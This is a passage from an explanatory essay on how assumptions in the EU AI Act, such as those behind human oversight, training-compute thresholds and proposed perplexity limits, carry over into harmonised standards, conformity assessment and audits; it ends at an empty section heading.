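# How mistaken assumptions in AI rules pass into technical standards and audits

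## How a law on AI becomes a test that a company passes

Laws on artificial intelligence state most requirements in broad terms. For example, a system must be accurate enough for its use, people must be able to oversee it, and the company behind it must manage its risks. Companies and inspectors need more detail, so committees of experts write technical standards that explain how to meet the requirements. Auditors then work from the clauses of a standard. An audit criterion is an item they check, together with the evidence that counts as meeting it.

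AI rules rest on beliefs about what AI systems are like. For instance, a rule that requires a check before sale achieves little if later updates make the system dangerous. A rule's implicit model is the set of claims about AI systems that the rule needs to be true but does not state or defend. One of these claims is a load-bearing assumption if, when it is false, complying with the rule no longer achieves the rule's purpose. Finding such assumptions requires knowing which documents link a law to a certificate, who writes them and what legal force each one has.

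The European Union's AI Act has a long chain of such documents. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that the Act is modelled on product safety law, unlike earlier EU laws on digital technology such as the 2016 data protection regulation. Since 1985, EU legislators have confined many product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards bodies. This system covered toys and lifts long before it covered AI.

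### From the Act to a cited standard

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Under the Act, the company is the provider, the body that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service. An employer that uses the software is a deployer. The software is a "high-risk" system because hiring is among the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The provider must therefore meet Articles 9 to 15, which cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires the provider to run a quality management system. The European Parliament and the Council of member states adopted these articles, which bind every provider of a high-risk system. How the articles apply depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions,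 sales material and technical documentation.

Next, the European Commission, the EU's executive, asks two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. CEN and CENELEC can decline. If they accept, the request governs their work, but it places no duty on AI companies. The Commission made its first request in May 2023, before the Act was final, with a deadline of April 2025. *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), known as mandate M/613, replaced that request. It covers ten topics: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

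The decision is not quite consistent about the kind of standard required. Its preamble describes harmonised standards as performance-based, but its annex also accepts specifications of process or methodology. A process standard for the hiring software can prescribe how the company tests its rankings without setting how good the rankings have to be.

CEN and CENELEC gave the drafting to CEN/CLC/JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in June 2021, whose experts join through national standards bodies. Seven Commission officials observe the work without a vote. Finished drafts go to public enquiry, where any stakeholder can comment. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, dates the first of these enquiries, on quality management, to 30 October 2025. Outsiders see little before the enquiry because the two organisations share working documents only with the participating bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory,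 a campaign group, complained about this to the European Ombudsman, which found no maladministration by the Commission in a decision of 25 November (European Ombudsman, 2026). Two days later, however, the Ombudsman announced a request for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The European Commission must assess a finished standard before it can have legal effect under the Act. In its reply to the ombudsman's inquiry, the Commission said that officials use a checklist for this. Among other things, the standard should be coherent with EU legislation, avoid interpreting legal requirements, leave no room for arbitrary choices and contain reproducible tests. About a dozen officials tried the checklist on all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope,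 and with how they fitted together. The criteria that the Commission describes do not include a known-failure test, in which someone tests a standard, auditor or certifier by submitting a product known to be unfit and seeing whether it is rejected.

If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Once cited there, the standard counts as part of EU law. Companies are still free to ignore it, but those that follow it gain a presumption of conformity, so they are presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The European Commission's guidance on AI standards explains that public authorities then bear the burden of disproving conformity. An annex to each cited standard maps the Act's requirements to the standard's clauses, and the presumption applies only to the requirements covered.

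So far, one standard for the AI Act has completed this process. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, on quality management, on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. It is a management system standard, which covers how an organisation runs its processes, not how a particular product behaves. The hiring company could therefore follow every clause and still sell software that ranks people badly.

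There is also some doubt about how far the presumption from EN 18286 extends. In the text of the Act reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, the presumption for high-risk systems applies to the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, which contains Articles 9 to 15. Quality management is covered by Article 17, in Section 3. The Commission evidently thinks a standard can give the presumption for Article 17 as well, since it examined an existing international standard for that purpose, though it rejected that one. An amendment of July 2026 also mentions a presumption for both sections, but only in a passage about future standards that combine the Act with other product laws.

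### Who assesses the system

Before a provider can sell an AI system, it must show through a procedure called conformity assessment that the system meets the legal requirements. Depending on the type of system, the provider either does the assessment itself or involves a notified body, an organisation that a state has designated to carry out such assessments under EU law.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | When the duties start |
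|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1) | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure (Annex III, points 2 to 8) | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in toys, lifts, medical devices and similar products (Annex I, Section A) | The provider or a notified body, depending on the law for that product | 2 August 2028 |
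| AI in machinery, vehicles and aircraft (Annex I, Section B) | Depends on the law for that product, once it includes requirements for AI | By 2 August 2028 for machinery; varies for the rest |

The company that makes the hiring software therefore assesses itself. Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* sets out the procedure. The provider checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17, that the technical documentation shows compliance with the essential requirements, and that the design process and plans for monitoring after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. No outside body has to examine the software before it reaches employers, and none issues a certificate. The same procedure applies to seven of the eight areas in Annex III, although the Commission has the power to involve notified bodies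 later.

On the other route, a notified body assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation, and issues a certificate if it is satisfied. Biometric providers can avoid this only where there are harmonised standards or "common specifications", a substitute that the Commission can write itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, if the standards committee has not finished the remaining standards by December 2027, a facial recognition company would need an outside assessor, whatever the quality of its own work. For police, immigration and asylum systems, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

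For AI inside regulated products, the Act uses the assessment procedure from the law that covers the product. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) mapped all of these procedures in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. They know the system first-hand because they work for Germany's accreditation body, the public authority that confirms that assessors are competent. They objected, among other things, that many of the procedures involve no audit of the provider's quality management. This objection is now much weaker, because the July 2026 amendment requires an assessment of quality management for these products too.

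Their other main objection still applies. AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the law on that product already requires an outside assessment. If it doesn't, adding an AI safety component does not make the system high-risk, even though the AI may make the product more dangerous than it was when legislators classified it. The Act's own preamble states that product laws do not deal with risks specific to AI.

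### The late standards and the new dates

CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline and then the extended deadline of 31 August 2025, which had given them about ten weeks. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, every requested standard except EN 18286 was still in development. Nine of the ten topics, including human oversight, accuracy and risk management, therefore have no cited standard.

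*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed the law's duties for high-risk AI. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The legislators cited the late standards and the late appointment of national authorities as reasons.

The Commission originally proposed starting the duties only once standards and other support tools were in place, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Parliament and Council chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will start whether or not the committee has finished. The hiring company might then have to comply with Article 14 on human oversight with no cited standard to follow. The Commission has mentioned guidance as a stopgap, and it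 told the ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications. The standardisation request expires on 28 February 2027, nine months before the first duties begin, so the Commission may have to renew it.

A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have their own chapter in the Act, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for them. Their providers can follow a code of practice, but doing so does not give them a presumption of conformity.

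Other chains are much shorter. In New York City, the council passed a law requiring bias audits of hiring software, and a city department wrote the calculation that auditors must perform into its own rules. The calculation did not have to go through a standards committee or the Official Journal, so the department that picked the wrong measure could also replace it. Voluntary certification doesn't require a law. A company hires a certifier to audit it against an international standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, and shows the certificate to customers. The Commission found that standard unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and its overall objective differ from the Act's, so a company can hold a genuine certificate without meeting that article's requirements.

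### Where an assumption can enter, be copied or drop out

The belief that a person can catch an AI system's errors enters the European chain when legislators require human oversight in Article 14. The Commission copies this requirement into the request as one of the ten topics, and can add assumptions of its own. M/613 directs the standards at risks that "arise from the design and development" of systems in view of their intended purpose, which poorly describes harm caused by how busy recruiters use a ranking. It also defines the state of the art partly by accepted good practice, which may not yet exist for a new kind of system.

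The experts on the committee have to turn the belief into something a company can demonstrate. They might ask for a stop button and a training record, which are easy to check but don't show that recruiters notice bad rankings. By then the belief is no longer stated in the text, although the clause is useless unless it is true. Outsiders can object during the public enquiry if they can work out the assumption behind the clause.

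The Commission's assessment does not catch mistakes in the Act itself, because officials check the standard against the Act. A standard that reproduces a mistake in the Act passes, while one that corrects it could fail for departing from the legal text. Once the standard is cited, an authority that doubts the hiring software has to argue against a presumption that it complies. Parliament or a member state can formally object to a cited standard, but only on the ground that it falls short of the law's requirements, which again takes those requirements as given.

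Assessors can also inherit assumptions from the list of system types for which a state designates them. Regulation 2026/1744 added such a list to the Act. It has separate codes for systems that process text, images or structured data. AI agents, which plan and take series of actions through other software with little human involvement, fall under a residual code for "other emerging AI technologies". A notified body with that code has shown competence in a category whose members may have little in common.

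The last step is the provider's own check, which under internal control consists largely of comparing the company's processes and documents with each other. An employer who buys the hiring software receives the instructions and the declaration of conformity, but not the objections from the enquiry or the committee's reasons for choosing a stop button.

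## Finding what a law assumes about AI systems

Legislators rarely state their assumptions about AI, but these are usually in the same parts of a law. A reader can check those parts in order: the definitions, the people and companies made responsible, the event that starts their duties, any numerical thresholds, the required safeguards, and the exemptions. For each provision, the reader writes a plain sentence stating what must be true for it to work.

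An assumption should be written as a claim about systems, companies or people that could be false. For example, someone could test the claim "A recruiter who looks at a ranking can tell when it is wrong", whereas "People must oversee high-risk systems" only repeats a duty.

The reader then supposes that the assumption is false and that every company follows the rule fully. If the rule would no longer protect anyone, it depends on the assumption. Many rules would still protect people even if an assumption behind them were false. For example, the European Commission holds that no other kind of output gives an AI model as wide a range of abilities as language does, and it relies on this claim when it decides which models count as general-purpose. Suppose a model that only controls robots proved just as versatile. It would not meet the Commission's usual criterion. But under the Commission's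 *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model that does not meet the criterion still counts if it can in fact perform a wide range of tasks well. The mistake would cause delays and disputes, but the law could still protect people as long as someone noticed the model.

A law can define AI systems soundly and still go wrong in later provisions, so it helps to check all of them. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, point out that the AI Act does not define an agent. Legislators chose a broad definition of an AI system so that they would not have to rewrite it whenever the technology changed, and agents satisfy every element of it. The difficulty is in deciding who is responsible. An agent that runs on another company's model involves both a model and a system, which the Act regulates separately, and often two companies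 with different duties. According to Nannini and colleagues, earlier legal scholarship has found that several of the Act's assumptions hold less well here: that AI comes as discrete products, that its risks stay fixed, and that each company keeps to one role.

A law's exemptions show what its drafters considered safe. Under the AI Act, providers that release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence do not have to supply certain documentation, unless the model poses "systemic risk". This exemption makes sense only if people can learn enough about an open model from what its provider has published, and if the test for systemic risk identifies the dangerous open models. If the test misses a dangerous open model, its provider does not have to supply that documentation.

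Read in this way, the AI Act rests mainly on the following claims.

| Part of the law | In the AI Act | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Separate rules for models and for systems | Regulators can trace a danger to one or the other |
| Responsible parties | Provider and deployer | The company with the duty can change how the system behaves |
| Trigger | Sale or first use | Systems do little harm before then |
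| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations in training | The most dangerous models take the most computing to train |
| Safeguards | Risk management for an intended purpose | The provider can foresee how people will use the system |
| Safeguards | Human oversight | A person can notice a wrong output in time to stop it |
| Exemptions | Open-source models without systemic risk | Published information makes up for the missing documentation |

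### Mistakes, simplifications, values and fictions

If one of these claims is false, legislators did not necessarily make a mistake. They may have known it was false, or they may not have meant it as a factual claim. The difference matters to anyone who wants a rule changed, because each case calls for a different argument.

A mistaken assumption is one that the drafters believed and that evidence contradicts. Evidence was enough to correct one such error in the Commission's guidelines. When the Commission first consulted on them, it proposed a threshold for counting a model as general-purpose. Several of the examples behind that threshold were research models from universities and non-profits. The Commission later decided that these did not represent the models the Act was meant to cover, and raised the threshold.

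A deliberate simplification is a claim that the drafters know is only roughly true. For example, the Commission calls training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, "an imperfect proxy" for what the model can do. It uses the measure anyway because providers can estimate it fairly easily. Since the Commission already accepts that the proxy is imperfect, a critic has to show that it gets too many cases wrong or that a better measure is available.

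Measuring AI systems cannot refute a value choice. In its July 2026 amendment, the European Union banned AI systems intended for making realistic sexual images of people without their consent. Legislators justified the ban by appealing to dignity, autonomy and private life. But a value choice can come with a factual assumption. The ban also covers systems with other purposes if they foreseeably produce such images and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. This part of the ban works only if effective measures exist.

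A legal fiction treats something as true for legal purposes, whether or not it is. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, explains that further training by the original provider never counts as producing a new model. An engineer might well say that two years of further training had produced one. The fiction should be judged by whether it leads to sensible duties, because the Commission is not making a claim about engineering. It may do so here, since the provider stays responsible for later versions.

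The drafters' preambles, footnotes and consultation papers often show whether an assumption is a deliberate simplification. Even if it is, the law can still depend on it. The threshold for training compute is a good case to work through because the evidence on it has changed so quickly.

### Training compute as a measure of danger

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities once training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (additions, multiplications and similar steps). California's SB 53,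 a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations.

These laws assume that the most dangerous models take the most computing to train, and that models below the threshold are safe enough to go without the extra duties. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, adds that training thresholds are effective only if advanced models require large computing clusters that authorities monitor. Otherwise, a developer could cross the threshold without anyone knowing.

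Developers can estimate training compute before they start, using a rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameter should change.

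For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is well above the EU line but below California's. For a model with 30 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens, it gives 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 5.4 × 10²⁴, about half the EU line. The presumption doesn't apply to the smaller model, even though its developer trained it on twice as much text. The formula also leaves out the quality of the text, the efficiency of the training method, and what the developer did with the model afterwards.

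### Whether compute still tracks capability

For several years, the link between compute and capability was fairly reliable. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues cite "scaling laws", the regular improvements researchers observed as they trained models with more compute. But they also conclude that the link between capability and pretraining, the main training phase, has weakened, and they say they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier.

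The main reason is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Companies make them by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, which rewards successful attempts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how companies turned to this method after making little progress in scaling up pretraining. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one capability index, found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best scores rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

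A threshold can take some of this into account. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computing that directly contributes to changes in a model's parameters, which would include reinforcement learning. However, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that training a model to reason can take very little additional computing for the improvement it brings, and no measure of training includes the computing a model uses while it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests, using illustrative figures, that a capability which would take 10²⁶ operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons longer or tries many times. If this is even roughly right for some dangerous ability, a model could have that ability with a tenth of the training computing needed to reach the EU threshold.

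Distillation causes a similar problem. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability without repeating its training. The method has limits. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared training small models on worked-out reasoning with ordinary fine-tuning, using the same amount of computing. On open-ended tasks, training on reasoning worked as well or better from about 7 billion parameters upwards, while smaller models often produced reasoning that led nowhere. But even a model with 7 billion parameters is small enough that training it on 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10²³ operations, about a sixteenth of the EU threshold.

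Epoch AI's account of the same index explains that training methods keep improving, so developers can reach a given level of capability with less computing. The models that fall below a fixed threshold therefore become more capable each year. The threshold also catches more models that are no longer near the frontier, because companies keep spending more on training. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted about 30 public models above 10²⁵ operations in April 2025 and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues think a threshold works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so the EU threshold was already too low for that purpose when they wrote.

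### The defence of a first filter

Supporters of thresholds can accept most of this evidence. Erben and colleagues still regard compute as the best proxy available before release. A developer can estimate compute in advance, outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets, and it directs attention to companies that can afford to comply. Capability tests are a more direct measure, but someone has to build the model first. *Beyond Training* likewise treats thresholds as a useful first screen that regulators must supplement with other measures.

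The AI Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria in Annex XIII. As *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out, only one of those criteria concerns compute. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, is a possible candidate. It took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of the EU threshold, but *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that its capabilities would justify designation. The Commission would first have to accept that ESM3 is general-purpose, since it does not produce the language, images or video that the guidelines normally require.

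The ESM3 case also shows why the power to designate models below the threshold may have less effect in practice than on paper. A provider whose model is above the threshold has to notify the Commission, but officials have to find a model below it themselves, learn what it can do and give reasons for designating it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicted that the threshold would matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because companies can tell whether a model crosses it, while the Act's other tests are vague.

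How much an assumption matters depends on the law's other provisions and how they are used. If the Commission actively looks for dangerous models below 10²⁵ and designates them, the Act can still protect people when the threshold is wrong about some models. If it rarely does so, the Act's protection depends on the threshold being right. California's protection always depends on its threshold, because SB 53 as enacted gives no one the power to designate individual models, and a state department can only recommend a new definition to the legislature.

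### From the Act to the Commission's guidelines

Training compute was a late addition to the AI Act. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) recounts that legislators had built the Act around AI systems and their uses, then added a separate regime for general-purpose models when ChatGPT and similar models appeared during the negotiations. In CERRE's view, relying on a single number for training compute departed significantly from the Act's technology-neutral approach.

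The Commission then had to decide which models count as general-purpose. The Act defines them as models that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", but gives no test. Its preamble mentions models with at least a billion parameters. The Commission decided that it could not draw up a precise list of tasks and that companies needed something simple to check, so it converted the billion parameters into an amount of compute. Under the guidelines, a model is normally general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. By the rule of thumb, training a billion-parameter model on about 17 trillion tokens takes this many operations.

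At this stage the Commission gave the number a fairly limited role. In one of its examples, a speech transcription model trained with 10²⁴ operations passes the numerical test but is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. The guidelines also do not bind providers, although the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The Commission also used compute to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties. In principle, the company becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat the change as significant when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used for the original model. According to the Commission's FAQ on the Act, this will happen "only in exceptional circumstances", and most fine-tuning will not count.

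The rule produces some odd results. A third of the 400-billion-parameter model's training compute is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so another company could use 1.1 × 10²⁵ to modify it without becoming a provider. That is more than the 10²⁵ above which the Act presumes that an entire model poses systemic risk. According to the law firm Freshfields, if the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk is instead a third of 10²⁵. This is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, so a company that knows less about the model faces a much stricter limit.

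More seriously, the rule assumes that a modification changes a model roughly in proportion to the computing it uses. The evidence on reasoning models counts heavily against this. A short round of reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's abilities, and a company that applies one to another company's model will usually stay far below the one-third threshold. An alternative would be to test how the model's behaviour has changed. The Commission's research service published an outside study of this approach in the same collection as the report by Erben and colleagues. Such tests would cost companies more than a calculation and might miss things, but they would directly examine the change that the rule is about.

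### The proposal to measure prediction instead

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI developers should instead compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, using natural logarithms, and a perplexity of 2. Lower values of both mean better predictions.

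Pachocki believes that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress in prediction, and expects more of them at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.7. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes at length the proposal that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. The agreement would be an industry commitment with no legal force of its own.

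One clear advantage of perplexity over compute is that it reflects better pretraining methods even when the amount of computing stays the same. That matters more now than it did in 2025. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the figures OpenAI published for 13 models on text from its own codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A law that counted only operations would miss whatever part of this improvement came from better methods.

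Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but saw serious drawbacks in using it to set a limit. Loss describes the raw model before reinforcement learning, so it leaves out much of what makes a finished model capable. A limit on pretraining would also encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also look for better ways to train models while the limit held.

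The history of OpenAI's models supports Kaplan's point about the omission. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, interprets the same data as showing that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely after pretraining. A limit on perplexity would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

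In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models whose parameters are public and found that, among models with equal perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it does, partly because companies under a limit would put more effort into whatever the limit didn't cover.

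Comparisons between companies are a smaller problem. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its models' perplexity per token and makes them look closer to any limit. OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to adjust for, and Ivanov did so in the study of open models.

Gaming is harder to deal with. A company that wants to stay below a compute threshold has to train with less computing or conceal some of it. Under a perplexity limit, it can make the model's score worse while leaving the model almost as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that occurs in real text, but it could still be extremely capable.

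Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a limit on perplexity as a first standard that developers could improve over time, provided that a reasonable third party decides whether companies comply. They propose that outside auditors check the training methods and data for tricks, but concede that it may be unclear what counts as one. For instance, if a company started training its models to predict several tokens at once instead of only the next one, an auditor would have to decide whether that was ordinary research or a way around the limit.

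## How drafters carry a law's assumptions into a standard

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks until what remains is acceptable, but it gives no numerical limit or detailed method. CEN and CENELEC's joint committee, JTC 21, has to supply the method. Its current draft standard, *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228), went out for public enquiry in May 2026. The draft's assumptions are fairly easy to trace, because a note under most definitions identifies the source of the wording and lists the committee's changes.

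### Definitions from the Act

The committee took thirteen definitions from the Act, including those of "AI system", "provider" and "intended purpose", and changed them very little. In the definition of an AI system, it removed the opening words and replaced "may" with "can". In the definition of post-market monitoring, it shortened "all activities" to "activities" and added a note that the term covers all of them.

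Drafters have a good reason to copy the Act's definitions. If the standard defined AI systems more narrowly than the Act, the law would cover some systems that the standard did not, and companies would argue about the difference. But copying also moves the Act's assumptions into a document that engineers use as a technical reference, where those assumptions look like settled terminology.

Some of the copied definitions also depend on each other. "Performance" means a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and the provider decides what that purpose is. A company that sells hiring software might state that its rankings only suggest the order in which recruiters read applications. If recruiters stop after the first twenty, the software has in effect rejected everyone else, but a bad ranking would still seem a minor fault when judged against the stated purpose.

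The draft gives providers a way to catch this by also requiring them to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The committee added notes to the Act's definition explaining that such misuse can be unintentional and covers all types of relevant users. Whether the assumption does any harm therefore depends on how realistically the company predicts what recruiters will do.

A standard can also inherit assumptions from another standard. prEN 18228, the draft risk standard, cites a second draft, on logging, transparency and human oversight, as a "normative reference", which means some or all of the second draft's content becomes a requirement of prEN 18228. The citation has "20XX" instead of a year because the committee had not finished the second standard. If the finished version is based on an overestimate of what human overseers can notice, companies that follow the risk standard may count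 weak oversight as a working safeguard.

### A method from medical devices

Much of the remaining vocabulary comes from older standards. The definition of "risk management" is from ISO/IEC Guide 63, which advises people who write standards for medical devices. "Risk management file" is from ISO 14971, the main standard on managing the risks of those devices. The draft also closely follows the order of steps in ISO 14971, in which a company analyses the risks, evaluates them, controls them, judges what remains and keeps collecting information after sale.

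Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer starts with a hazard and works out how it could lead to harm. For a drug pump, the hazard might be a wrong flow rate, the hazardous situation a patient connected to the pump at the time, and the harm an overdose. The AI draft adds a "risk scenario" to this sequence. For the hiring software, the hazard might be past hiring data that favours men, and the risk scenario might be that the software learns to rank women lower. The hazardous situation would then be a qualified woman ranked below the point where recruiters stop reading, and the harm would be her lost chance of a job.

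This method assumes that a company can list most of what might go wrong. This assumption is reasonable for a pump and perhaps for a ranking tool, but much less so for a system that people use in ways its provider never considered. The draft partly allows for this by requiring companies to repeat the analysis throughout the system's life. The committee also added a clause on testing and an annex on fundamental rights, neither of which comes from the medical template. However, the annex is "informative", so a company can follow the standard without using it.

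The draft describes risk in terms of the probability of harm and its severity. The Act defines risk in almost the same way, and product safety standards had used this definition for years before the Act. Because the law and the template contained the same idea, neither gave the committee a reason to question the other.

The definition can hide how a risk is distributed. Suppose the hiring software wrongly screens out a qualified applicant once in every 1,000 applications. Among two million applicants, it would wrongly reject 2,000. If the errors fall evenly, each applicant faces a small risk. But if they all fall on the 1% of applicants with foreign degrees, those 20,000 people have a one in ten chance of wrongful rejection, although the overall probability is still one in 1,000. The calculation shows this higher risk only if the company does it separately for that group.

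### Accepted practice and acceptable risk

Under the draft, providers must take account of the "state of the art" when they decide whether a system is fit to sell. The definition comes from another ISO/IEC guide. According to a note to the definition, the term means what people currently and generally accept as good practice, which need not include "the latest scientific research still in an experimental stage". The Commission's request to the committee had already defined the term partly by accepted practice.

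Relying on accepted practice spares companies from having to adopt every promising idea in the research literature and gives assessors something fairly stable to check, but accepted practice can be out of date or wrong. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre for the people drafting the standards, warned that many AI techniques reach products very soon after leaving the lab, and that existing international standards did not address many modern systems, including those based on generative AI. A company could therefore sell a system built on a new technique before any method of checking it counted as state of the art.

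The draft also leaves the hardest decision to the provider, because it requires "objective criteria for risk acceptability" without specifying acceptable risk levels. Two companies selling similar hiring software could set different limits on wrongful rejections, document their reasons and both comply. Under the Commission's checklist for standards, clauses should leave no room for arbitrary choices. This one seems to fail that test, unless the draft's requirements for setting the criteria turn out to be very strict.

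In the committee's defence, the standard has to cover exam marking as well as border control, and no single level of risk would suit both. The Joint Research Centre accepted that a general standard could not prescribe a risk treatment for every system, but it asked for clear requirements on outcomes as well as processes.

Legislators left the meaning of "acceptable" to the standard, and the committee has passed that decision on to companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, concluded that neither the Act nor its standards were likely to answer the difficult legal and political questions that the essential requirements raise. The draft works only if companies choose limits that the people affected would find tolerable. The company that makes the hiring software has a commercial reason to choose lenient ones, and it also assesses its own compliance.

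### What Annex ZA does

Committee members may well notice a doubtful assumption in the Act, but they can do little about it. Part of the reason is Annex ZA, the table that maps the Act's requirements to a standard's clauses and so sets the limits of the presumption of conformity. In prEN 18228, for example, a row could pair Article 9's duty to identify foreseeable risks with the clauses on risk identification. The table itself places no duties on companies.

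But the table gives the committee a reason to write a clause for each requirement in the Act, including any that rest on a false assumption. A danger that the Act overlooks has no row in the table. The committee could still write a clause about it, but companies would gain no legal benefit from following that clause, and the companies on the committee would have a reason to oppose it.

The Commission's checklist narrows the choices further. Besides discouraging standards from interpreting the law, it asks for requirements on a product's design and properties, not on a company's competence or resources. (prEN 18228 has clauses on management responsibilities and the competence of personnel, as ISO 14971 does, and these fit that criterion awkwardly.)

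The committee can still make some improvements. If its members concluded that recruiters rarely notice bad rankings, they could require the company to test whether real recruiters catch errors planted in the rankings. This would make the Act's oversight requirement more demanding without contradicting it. But only legislators could decide that oversight doesn't work for this kind of software and require something else instead.

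The committee can also leave a provision out of its standards, as it did with Article 10(5), which lets providers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias under strict conditions. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport, who leads one of the committee's working groups, explains that the article permits this use but does not require it, and that the committee lacked earlier work to build on and specific knowledge of the subject. Providers therefore have to work out for themselves when using such data is "strictly necessary".

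### Risk to whom?

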